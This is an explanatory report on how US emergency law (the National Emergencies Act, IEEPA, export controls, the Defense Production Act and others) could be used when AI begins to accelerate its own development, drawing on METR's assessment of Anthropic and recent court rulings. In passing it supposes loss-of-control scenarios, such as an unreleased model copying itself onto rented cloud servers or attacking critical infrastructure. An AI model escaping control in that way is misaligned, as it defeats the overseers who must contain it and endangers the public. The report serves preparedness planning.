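# Government emergency powers and crisis decisions at the threshold of transformative AI

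## What the threshold is and what a government would have to decide

An emergency power is a legal power that becomes available or expands when a government declares an emergency or finds that one exists. Governments have used such powers in wars, epidemics and banking panics. A newer question is how they would work if the emergency were the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the economy and society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. That definition depends on effects in the world, so no test of a single model can settle whether the model meets it.

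A related development, recursive self-improvement, may come earlier. Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes it as techniques by which AI systems help improve later versions of themselves. That description would cover both a coding assistant that fixes a bug in a training program and a system that designs, trains and tests its successor with no human help. Emergency planners care mostly about the second case, because the pace of progress would then no longer depend on how many researchers a company could hire.

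The threshold is the point at which people judge transformative AI, or AI that largely builds its own successor, to be near or present. The window is the period, probably months long, between someone first recognizing the threshold and the time when no government can change the outcome, for instance because copies of a dangerous system have spread too widely to recall. The first to recognize the threshold will most likely be staff at a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models), so part of the window may well pass before any official knows it has opened.

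### Why some expect months and others a slow change

The expectation of a short window rests on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) presents a scenario for the US government built around this loop. Both the loop and the details of the scenario were assumptions at the time. In the scenario, one generation of models doubles or triples the pace of a company's research. Early estimates for the next generation show a tenfold gain, and the company, afraid of its competitors, uses the new system for its own research anyway.

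In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent the acceleration from continuing over the next year.

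If overall progress doubles, the researchers' own work must have sped up by much more. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, sets out the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capability grows with the computing power spent on training and with the efficiency of the methods. Suppose each normally supplies half of a year's progress. If the total doubles while computing power grows as before, better methods must supply three times what they used to, though Cotra allows for a factor of two to three. Better methods come from researchers' labor and from computing power for experiments. If these two count equally, output rises only with the square root of labor, so two to three times the output takes four to nine times the labor. Each improvement is also harder to find than the last, which raises the estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic's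 staff informally report about twelvefold. If the multiplier keeps growing with each model, what Cotra calls the naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

Mowshowitz (2026) reads the evidence similarly in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year.

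Other evidence looks more like a steady climb. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index, and the best score on it has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. No month stands out in that trend. Mowshowitz grants that, judging by public models alone, the rate of progress may not have changed apart from one jump, but argues that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Yet METR's own estimate drops from about 2 to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, and it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analysts treat the benchmarks.

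The cause of the speed-up is also in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. Counting that extra computing power brings the share of the speed-up due to AI below 50%. If Tadepalli is right, the loop is weaker than it looks, and limits on research computing would slow it. The August note *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) similarly reports that AI-driven methods had beaten the best known results on a series of optimization problems at trivial cost, but overall progress had not visibly sped up.

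Self-improving AI could arrive years before it transforms society. The Industrial Revolution took decades, and hospitals, factories and ministries would need time to reorganize around even a very capable system. The speed of the change matters for emergency law because governments could pass ordinary legislation, with hearings and amendments, if it were slow, but would have to rely mostly on existing powers if it took only months.

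### Whether anyone could recognize the threshold

Google DeepMind gave two accounts of its automated research within about six weeks that appear to conflict. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), released in October 2026, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though it also found that some components were becoming automated while humans remained involved. AI was by then writing more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. In an interview published on November 29, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind its growing capabilities.

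Both statements can be true. "End-to-end" refers to the whole path from an idea to a finished model, and a tool can transform one stage without shortening the whole path if another stage, such as waiting for experiments to run, limits the overall speed. Kavukcuoglu may also have used the term in its broad sense, in which AI that helps engineers debug a model already counts. A minister could cite the interview to justify declaring an emergency or the safety report to justify waiting.

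Anthropic tried to avoid this vagueness by drawing a line in its own safety policy. As Cotra describes it, the company counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" when two conditions hold: capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating the work rather than to more computing power or other inputs. Even with this precise definition, people disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the line. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it still called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the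 leading indicators. A few months later, Anthropic stated in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. Tadepalli's argument is about the second condition.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that Anthropic's models as of July 15 carried a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out on November 5, sixteen weeks after that date.

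Better access would help only partly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep confidential material from other developers. A government could perhaps demand the full version, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine them. Public indicators are weaker still. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes saturating benchmarks, frontier laboratories disclosing less, and independent tests that do not always confirm what developers report. Economic statistics describe conditions some months earlier, as one expert remarks in Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*, so they would show a transformation late.

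Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether somebody has crossed it, can by itself block coordinated action, as it has in climate negotiations. A government that waits for consensus on the threshold could easily wait until it is too late to act.

### What a state can do

There are seven broad kinds of action open to a government that decides it cannot wait.

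- It can demand information: test results, training plans, incident reports, the share of research that AI performs.
- It can demand access, by placing its own evaluators inside a company or testing models before their release.
- It can ration computing power, deciding who may use the large clusters of specialized chips that training requires, and for what purpose.
- It can halt training or release. An order against release alone would do little about self-improvement, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.
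- It can take over a developer, through ownership or through control of its decisions.
- It can act with other states, for instance by agreeing on common limits or sharing warnings.
- It can pass a law. This is usually the slowest course, and often the only one when no existing power fits.

Each of these labels covers a range of actions. Mengesha and colleagues describe every government capability as a function applied to a target, so "contain" means different things for computing power, a model, a deployed service and a piece of infrastructure. In their pilot ratings, mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule they tried. Containing deployed systems ranked first only when they limited the comparison to measures able to stop a crisis outright. This suggests a government could start coordinating before deciding how much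 risk to accept, but the research team produced the ratings itself and rated only 13 of 65 capabilities.

### The five steps and the time they take

Every crisis decision has five steps: detecting, assessing, authorizing, enforcing and returning to normal. Officials who treat them as one tend to overestimate how fast they can act, because a power that a president can invoke in an afternoon may first require months of fact-finding.

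Detecting means that the government learns something has changed. In the scenario by Wasil and colleagues, some employees of the developer see the danger but do not know whom in government to contact. Assessing means working out what the change amounts to, and METR's study shows how long that can take. It took eleven weeks, about as long as the wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed before a much stronger model is allowed to help build the next one. METR had the company's cooperation throughout, and a hostile company would have slowed the study down. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's staffing at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, so a larger team might have finished sooner.

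Authorizing means finding or creating a suitable legal power and getting the right person to use it. In the United States, lawyers would probably look early at the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Enforcing means making the order take effect, which could involve getting a cloud provider to shut off machines, checking that it has done so, and defending the order in court. Returning to normal means ending the measure and giving back whatever the state took. Officials have to plan for this when they authorize the measure, because a measure with no end date continues until somebody is willing to stop it.

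The first four steps use up the window. Usable time is what they leave:

usable time = window − (time to detect + time to assess + time to authorize + time to enforce)

Suppose a government has a 26-week window in which to act. If officials take 4 weeks to learn of the change, 11 to assess it, 6 to authorize a response and 4 to enforce it, the measure has one week left in which to do any good. Only the 11-week figure comes from a real case, and the others are invented, but small changes in any of them can decide whether the measure takes effect before or after the window closes.

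Simple addition assumes that each step waits for the one before, but some steps can overlap. If lawyers draft the order while evaluators are still at work, and only one week of authorizing remains when the assessment ends, the same example leaves 6 weeks instead of 1. The formula should therefore subtract elapsed calendar time, counting overlapping weeks once. The overlap is limited because nobody can assess a change before detecting it, or lawfully enforce an order before someone has authorized it. Governments can also split the decision. A demand for information does little harm if the alarm proves false, so officials can issue it on weak evidence and use the answers to judge whether a halt is justified. A temporary halt that works also lengthens the window, which the formula treats as fixed.

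Each step can be shortened by a different kind of preparation. For detection, Wasil and colleagues recommend regular interviews with developers' employees, a hotline staffed by people trained to recognize an AI emergency, and auditors resident inside companies, modeled on nuclear inspectors. Auditors who already know a company's systems would also save time on assessment. Agreed triggers and a clear division of responsibility among agencies shorten authorization, and drills show where enforcement would stall.

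Mengesha and colleagues suggest finding gaps in preparedness by asking who would detect an unreleased model that copied itself onto rented cloud computers today, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency would have to consult, and what legal powers it could use to stop the model. When they rated 13 capabilities against scenarios of this kind, they judged that in the vast majority of cases a government would have to prepare the capability beforehand to use it in time. Governments could rely in part on existing institutions in biological and cyber crises, but not in a loss of control over an AI system. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so the response would fail if any one of them were missing.

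## What a US president can do in an emergency, and what the courts have refused

Declaring a national emergency does not by itself give a president any new power. Every presidential order must rest on the Constitution or an act of Congress, and the Constitution contains very little about emergencies. Its clearest emergency provision allows the suspension of habeas corpus (a prisoner's right to make the government justify the detention to a judge) during a rebellion or invasion, and the drafters put it in the article about Congress.

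Emergency power in the United States comes mostly from statutes. Congress has passed many provisions that a president can use only after declaring an emergency, and the National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets the procedure for activating them. The president signs a proclamation, sends it to Congress immediately and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The president must also name the statutes the administration intends to use, either in the proclamation or in a later order. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it in the 90 days before its anniversary. Congress can end it sooner by joint resolution, but the president can veto that, so ending an emergency against the president's wishes usually takes two-thirds of both houses.

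The National Emergencies Act doesn't define an emergency or require evidence that one exists. A president could declare one over AI in an afternoon, based only on a developer's warning. Finding a statute whose text covers the order the president wants to give would take longer.

### The steel mills

In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea and a steelworkers' strike hours away, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. No statute authorized the seizure, and Truman relied on his general powers as chief executive and commander in chief. The owners sued, and a district judge ruled for them three weeks later, but an appeals court let the government keep the mills during the appeal. Eight weeks after the seizure, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had acted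 unlawfully. Truman returned the mills, and the union struck for more than seven weeks.

Judges today rely less on the majority opinion than on a concurrence by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts by their relation to the will of Congress:

- With authorization from Congress, the president's power is at its greatest, because it combines the president's own authority with everything Congress can delegate.
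- Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", in which the pressure of events may count for more than legal theory.
- Against the expressed or implied will of Congress, the president keeps only those powers that the Constitution gives to the president and that Congress cannot take away.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group. Congress had passed laws for handling strikes and property in wartime, and in 1947 it had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize struck plants. If an administration took over or shut down an AI developer without a statute, courts would likewise look at what Congress had enacted and what it had turned down.

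Presidents can win cases in the middle group. During the Iran hostage crisis, President Jimmy Carter suspended Americans' legal claims against Iran. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026), the Supreme Court found in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* that the emergency statute Carter had cited did not authorize the suspension. The justices upheld it anyway because Congress had shown that it accepted broad executive action in that field. The Court has since described the decision as "exceedingly narrow".

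### The emergency tariffs and the major questions doctrine

The most important recent ruling on emergency power is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026. Six justices held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 does not allow the president to impose tariffs. President Trump had used the act to do so in 2025, after declaring emergencies over illicit drugs and the trade deficit. No earlier president had used it for tariffs.

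The case depended on whether a president's power under IEEPA to "regulate" importation includes the power to impose tariffs. The government argued that a tariff is a way of regulating. The majority replied that when Congress delegates the power to tax, it does so separately and expressly. It added that none of the surrounding verbs in the statute, such as "block" and "prohibit", is about raising money. The government also argued that a president who may ban imports outright must be able to take the milder step of imposing tariffs. The majority rejected this because it considered tariffs different in kind from the act's other powers.

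Chief Justice John Roberts also invoked the major questions doctrine, the rule that Congress must clearly authorize any vast power the executive claims. Courts are especially suspicious when officials find a sweeping new power in an old statute. Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of the opinion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the text and thought the doctrine unnecessary. Three dissenters believed IEEPA authorized the tariffs clearly enough to satisfy the doctrine.

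The three votes for the major questions doctrine probably understate the obstacle to an emergency order against an AI company. All three dissenters had joined Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett in 2023, when the Court used the doctrine to strike down the cancellation of student loans, a domestic program that rested on an emergency statute. A president who used a decades-old law to take charge of AI development would need to persuade at least two of those six justices, even with the support of the other three.

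The majority objected to taxation under IEEPA but did not narrow the act's powers to block and prohibit transactions. An order that bans a transaction is therefore easier to defend under IEEPA than the tariffs were, provided it meets the act's other conditions.

### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

IEEPA is the legal basis of most American sanctions. Once the president has declared an emergency, the act lets the government investigate, block, prohibit or compel transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Treasury uses it to freeze bank accounts and to forbid Americans to deal with listed people and companies. The Russia sanctions even ban the supply of certain cloud services.

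IEEPA applies only to a threat that comes "in whole or substantial part" from outside the United States. This is the main difficulty in using it against a dangerous model that an American company has built in an American data center. The government could instead cite the danger that foreign spies might steal the model or that a foreign laboratory might exploit it, and those threats would qualify. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, November 30, 2026) argues that Washington should treat the security of frontier laboratories, now a private business decision, as a national security responsibility. To the extent that such a policy is about foreign theft, it fits IEEPA much better than a policy about what a model might do by itself. But the act forbids a president to use its powers for any purpose other than dealing with the declared threat. An emergency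 declared over espionage could support rules on who may buy into a laboratory or do business with it, but it would be a poor basis for stopping research that officials fear for other reasons.

Foreign property interests are easier to find. Frontier developers have foreign customers, and many have foreign investors or suppliers. A government lawyer could therefore argue that IEEPA covers nearly every large AI company. But the same argument would apply to most large American companies, and a court that has just refused one expansive reading of the act may be reluctant to accept another.

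In 1988 Congress also passed the Berman Amendment, which bars the president from using IEEPA to restrict the import or export of "informational materials", such as publications, films and recordings. Nobody has settled whether this exemption covers an AI model or its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the point as arguable, and the company Legion LegalTech has already raised it in court. The exemption matters most if a government wants to cut off foreign users or stop a developer from publishing its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It has little bearing on training, because a company exports nothing by training a model.

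*AI Foundation Models and National Security* (2025) finds that American law can restrict foreign investment in AI companies and the export of their systems, but has had much more trouble restricting software itself, partly because people can use open-source code without any transaction. IEEPA regulates transactions, so it gives the president little control over a model once its weights are free to download.

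### Section 706 of the Communications Act

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which lawyers often cite as section 606, its number in the US Code, is the closest thing in American law to an off switch for communications. It gives the president two main shutdown powers, which apply under different conditions.

The first lets the president, after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or another national emergency, close radio stations and certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation, or hand them to a government department to run. The devices must be "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles", which AI chips are not. Congress added that language in 1951, when officials worried that enemy bombers would steer by American signals. All computers emit some radiation, and *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale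 and colleagues, 2024), a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, accordingly lists the provision as a power to seize or shut down electronic devices, "possibly including computers, servers", which is broader than the statute's wording.

The second power lets the president close or take control of facilities for wire communication, which would include much of the internet's cabling. It requires a war or a threat of war involving the United States, so a disaster or an economic emergency is not enough. A president who could honestly proclaim such a threat might be able to use the power to disconnect a data center from the network. That would cut off the model's users and could help contain a system trying to copy itself elsewhere, but a training run inside one building could continue.

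### Export controls

Unlike IEEPA and section 706, export controls need no declared emergency. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department decides which goods, software and technology need an export license. It can impose this requirement on a single company through a confidential "is informed" letter, without the public notice and comment that new rules normally require. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers.

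Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used the two devices together against Anthropic. It told the AI developer that it needed a license before giving any foreign person, anywhere, access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

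Whether the order was lawful depends on what Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, separates three possibilities. The model's weights are the easiest case for the government because they are the technology itself, but ordinary users never receive them. A control on weights would affect only Anthropic employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Particular answers might also count as exports if they contain information needed to build something already subject to export controls, such as a cyberweapon. Remote use of the running model is the hardest case, because export law has not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend the law to remote access. A court applying Jackson's approach might take the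 bill as evidence that Congress had not yet granted the power.

A Harvard Law Review essay is more skeptical. It points out that the letter applied to all foreigners, although the regulation it relied on concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, including China and Russia. It also cites a 2016 rulemaking in which Commerce explained that potential access to technology does not amount to receiving it. The government's best reply is that users can steal some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights, by asking it a huge number of questions and training a copy on the answers, a technique called distillation. The essay answers that a skilled engineer can likewise reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the finished program, with much labor, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs.

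No court ruled on any of this before the order ended. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23, and *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the company's complaint invoked the major questions doctrine. Meanwhile, Commerce relaxed the requirement for a list of named organizations (Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). It dropped the requirement on June 30, when the models had been out of public use for 18 days.

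This is the most tempting of the four powers for a president in a hurry, because the letter needs no proclamation or published reasons and can take effect the day it arrives. It may legally apply only to foreigners, but a company that cannot tell who is foreign has to apply it to everyone. Officials have also noticed its value as a threat. In October, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*.

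### Foreign-investment review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies led by the Treasury, reviews deals that give a foreign buyer control of an American company, as well as certain smaller foreign stakes in companies that hold critical technology or sensitive data. The committee can demand changes to a deal, and the president can block the deal or order the buyer to sell.

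The committee has no power over a developer with only American money. A developer that wants a large investment from a foreign sovereign fund may agree to conditions in return for approval, such as a government-approved security officer or limits on what the investor can see. In practice, this lets the government use the review to bargain over security, but only while a deal is pending or if it finds an old deal that nobody cleared. The process is also slow for a crisis. The law allows 45 days for a first review, another 45 for an investigation and 15 for the president's decision, a total of 15 weeks. The president's findings are largely immune from challenge in court, so a decision is unusually likely to stand once the president has made it.

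### How lawyers have ranked these powers

In a 2024 memorandum, Bullock and colleagues asked whether existing law could support a full system for tracking AI hardware and licensing the creation and release of frontier models. They concluded that it could not. They then reviewed every authority that might contribute to such a system, in descending order of relevance, and deliberately included some far-fetched ones. Parts of the memorandum are now out of date, but it is still a useful survey of these authorities.

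They put the Defense Production Act (DPA) first, followed by export rules, which they thought likely to see more use. They wrote that IEEPA "may be used further". They thought conditions on federal contracts were reasonably likely to play a part, since the government can set terms as a customer that it could not impose as a regulator. They expected no use of the Communications Act, and thought foreign-investment review could assist oversight but not provide it. They did not estimate the odds that any of these uses would survive in court, because too much would depend on the details. The memorandum predates both the tariff ruling and the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI, which had used the DPA to collect test results from developers.

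By May 2026 the White House was considering a system that would require developers to show the government their models before release. In *Kicking the Tires*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Ball and Frazier (2026) asked whether any statute would allow this. They considered three and quickly dismissed two, IEEPA and the Communications Act, because compulsory review of American companies would stretch either law further than courts would likely accept. The article doesn't argue this in detail, but the text of both laws supports it. IEEPA requires a foreign connection, and a vetting rule would apply to American companies with or without one. The emergency power in the Communications Act covers closing radio stations and telephone lines, which is unrelated to vetting models. Ball and Frazier also doubted that the third statute, the DPA, would work.

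They proposed a voluntary test instead, in which federal evaluators would examine a model two or three weeks before release. If the evaluators found that it threatened critical systems, the government's cybersecurity agency could consider whether a "significant incident" was imminent. If the agency decided that one was, this would open a fund to help states, cities and companies defend themselves. This emergency power applies to AI without stretching the law, because it only lets the government spend money on defense.

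Ball and Frazier's list did not include export controls. Five weeks after their article came out, the government used export controls to take two models off the market. A list of lawful powers is therefore a less reliable guide than officials might hope to which power an administration will use.

### Could a president order a company to stop a training run?

In a hypothetical, purely domestic case, an American company with American investors and staff is training a model in its own data center. Some of its researchers believe the model will be able to design its successor. The company has no plan to release the model. The president wants the training run stopped by the end of the week.

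The Constitution alone would probably not give the president the power to halt a training run. The president could argue that Congress has not legislated on training runs, which would put the order in Jackson's zone of twilight, and that the danger leaves no time to ask Congress. The company would answer that Congress has passed several laws on technology and national security, each with limits, and that none of them permits such an order. The government also pleaded urgency in *Youngstown*, during the Korean War, and lost. A halt is meant to come before any attack, but the president's position would be much stronger if the model were already attacking hospitals or power stations, since few judges would block a defense against an attack in progress.

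The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) would cover the company's foreign dealings, if it had any. An order under the act could block a foreign loan or a shipment of chips from abroad, which might prevent the next training run, but it could not easily stop a run on machines the company already owns. Under the Communications Act, the president could at most shut off the company's communication lines, and only if there were a war or a threat of one. Foreign-investment review would apply only if a foreign investor were involved.

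Export controls come closest to working if the company is less purely American than in this example. Suppose a third of the research team are foreign nationals without permanent residence. A license requirement on the weights would immediately bar them from working with the weights, and the run might stall. But the remaining staff could lawfully continue, and Rozenshtein warns that such a control could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem. The order would also be vulnerable in court if its real aim was to stop training, because the statute gives Commerce authority over exports.

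So the answer under these powers is probably no. The DPA is the remaining candidate, with difficulties of its own.

An unlawful order can still work for a while. The steel mills stayed in government hands for eight weeks, even though a judge ruled against the seizure after three. The tariffs lasted about a year because the lower courts that found them illegal paused their own rulings until the Supreme Court decided. Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours, and the dispute was over before any judge ruled on it. If the window is 26 weeks long, an eight-week halt would give officials substantial time to assess a model.

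A judge can suspend an order against a company within days if the company shows that it will probably win and would suffer lasting harm meanwhile, and national security arguments do not always prevail. In August a federal judge rejected the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic in a separate dispute as "illegal and baseless" (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). A month later a divided appeals panel in Washington accepted the Pentagon's security grounds for excluding Claude from its supply chain (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). A government that loses early also has a harder time with its next order, when the danger may be greater.

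Compliance would also be harder to check. In June, millions of customers could see that the two models were gone, but only the company's staff, and perhaps its power supplier, would know whether a training run had stopped.

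## What the Defense Production Act can and cannot compel from an AI developer

Of the laws a president might use against an AI company, Congress wrote only the Defense Production Act (DPA) to let presidents direct the everyday business of American industry. Congress passed it in September 1950, less than three months into the Korean War, when the military needed steel, aluminum and machine tools sooner than the market would supply them. Three of its seven original titles remain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026): Title I on priorities and allocations, Title III on financial aid, and Title VII, which contains the definitions and several general powers. A power to requisition property expired in 1953.

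Title I requires no declared emergency. The president only has to judge an order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The act defines national defense to include energy production, space, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, whether physical or "cyber-based". If officials feared that a model would attack the power grid, an order to its developer would plausibly fall within that definition. Which orders the act allows is harder to determine.

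### Priority orders, forced acceptance and allocation

The president can require that contracts needed for national defense "shall take priority over performance under any other contract or order". Commerce Department regulations set two grades of these priority orders, also called rated orders. A DO rating puts an order ahead of all ordinary commercial orders. A DX rating puts it ahead of DO orders too, and the Pentagon reserves it for a few programs of the highest urgency. Suppliers must pass the rating down to their own suppliers, so a rated order for a missile also gives priority to the orders for its circuit boards. The Defense Department rates hundreds of thousands of contracts a year, and few cause disputes. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, describes the AI version as queue-jumping, in which the government gets the same product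 as every other customer, only sooner.

The act also lets the president "require acceptance and performance" of priority orders from anyone the president finds capable of doing the work, so that a company cannot turn them down. It exempts employment contracts, so the government cannot use it to make the company's engineers stay and do the work.

The allocation power goes further, letting the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" and do so "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as national defense seems to require. James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, suspects that this broad wording is the kind government lawyers slip into bills "when no one is watching". Officials used the power during the Korean War to divide copper and aluminum between military and civilian factories. During the pandemic, the Trump and Biden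 administrations used it to steer medical supplies, vaccines and test kits to domestic needs. Baker has documented that presidents have otherwise barely used it since Korea.

Before using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must make two findings. The first is that the material is "scarce and critical" and essential to national defense. The second is that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without disrupting the civilian market badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship". The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition on all use of Title I, but the statute requires them only for control of the civilian market. The Pentagon can therefore give a truck contract a priority rating without making them. A plan to ration AI chips across the economy would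 need both findings, but an order about one company's data center probably would not.

Anyone who willfully disobeys a Title I order faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the prison term would matter to its executives. The Act also shields those who obey from liability for damages that result from complying, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A cloud provider that drops a customer to fill a rated order, for example, would not be liable to that customer. This protection gives companies a reason to comply with orders of doubtful legality, which is one way an unlawful order could be followed for weeks before a judge stops it.

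### Money, information and agreements among competitors

Title III only lets the government offer money, through loans, loan guarantees, purchase commitments and subsidies, when private industry would not otherwise supply what national defense needs. It is mainly useful for building capacity in advance, though in an AI emergency it could help pay for a secure government computing cluster or chip production. The sums are modest by industry standards. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal year 2020, $10 billion of it for the pandemic, and the DPA fund can carry over no more than $750 million from year to year. Direct purchases and subsidies that exceed $50 million for one shortfall also need an act of Congress.

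Of the act's powers, Title VII's information-gathering power would help most with detection. The president may obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including by inspecting a company's records and premises and taking sworn testimony, when this is necessary to administer or enforce the act.

President Biden used the Defense Production Act in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected them from theft, who held the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their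 location and total capacity. Commerce began collecting answers in early 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports on activity planned for the next six months. It never finished the rule, and President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025.

No court ruled on the reporting requirement. Its weak point was its link to the rest of the act, because the information power exists to serve the act's other provisions. Commerce argued that it had to know whether American industry could supply the military with capable and dependable models. Many Republicans called the requirement overreach, but it was much milder than a Title I order, since companies only had to tell the government what they were doing. Six months' notice of large training runs would have cut the time a government needs to detect a change. A threshold based on training size would miss much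 of what matters as AI nears self-improvement, such as the share of research that AI performs, but the information power does not bar an agency from asking about that too.

The third of these tools concerns competition law. If the leading developers agreed to wait a few months before training stronger models, antitrust lawyers would see competitors agreeing to restrict output. The DPA can protect such coordination through "voluntary agreements and plans of action". The president, or an official acting for the president, must first find a direct threat to national defense or to preparations for it. Companies can then work out an agreement under government supervision, with public notice and records of their meetings. The attorney general must also find, after consulting the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose.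 Companies that keep to the agreement then have a defense against antitrust suits and against claims that they broke other contracts to carry it out.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) made a voluntary agreement under the Act for medical supplies in 2020. The process took about three months during the pandemic, from the first public meeting in May to the final text in August. A draft agreed in calmer times could save much of that time. But nobody can force a developer to join, and if one important developer refuses, the others might decide that waiting is pointless.

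### A priority order for a safety test

Suppose the Commerce Department's AI evaluators learn of a worrying new model and need 10,000 chips for three weeks to test it. A large cloud provider has the chips but has rented them all out.

The government must attach the order to a program. Under a standing executive order, the secretary of homeland security can determine in writing that a civilian program is necessary to promote national defense. An authorized agency then sends the provider an order with a DO or DX rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the provider must follow the regulation. The provider normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. For emergency preparedness, the agency can shorten this to as little as 12 hours if a hazard is imminent and 6 if it has already occurred. In a 26-week window, shortening the wait from three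 weeks to half a day saves a considerable share of the usable time.

If the provider accepts, it reschedules its commercial customers and the government pays the normal price. The provider may not charge more for a rated order than for a comparable ordinary one. It also has several possible grounds for refusal, which are set out in 15 CFR 700.13:

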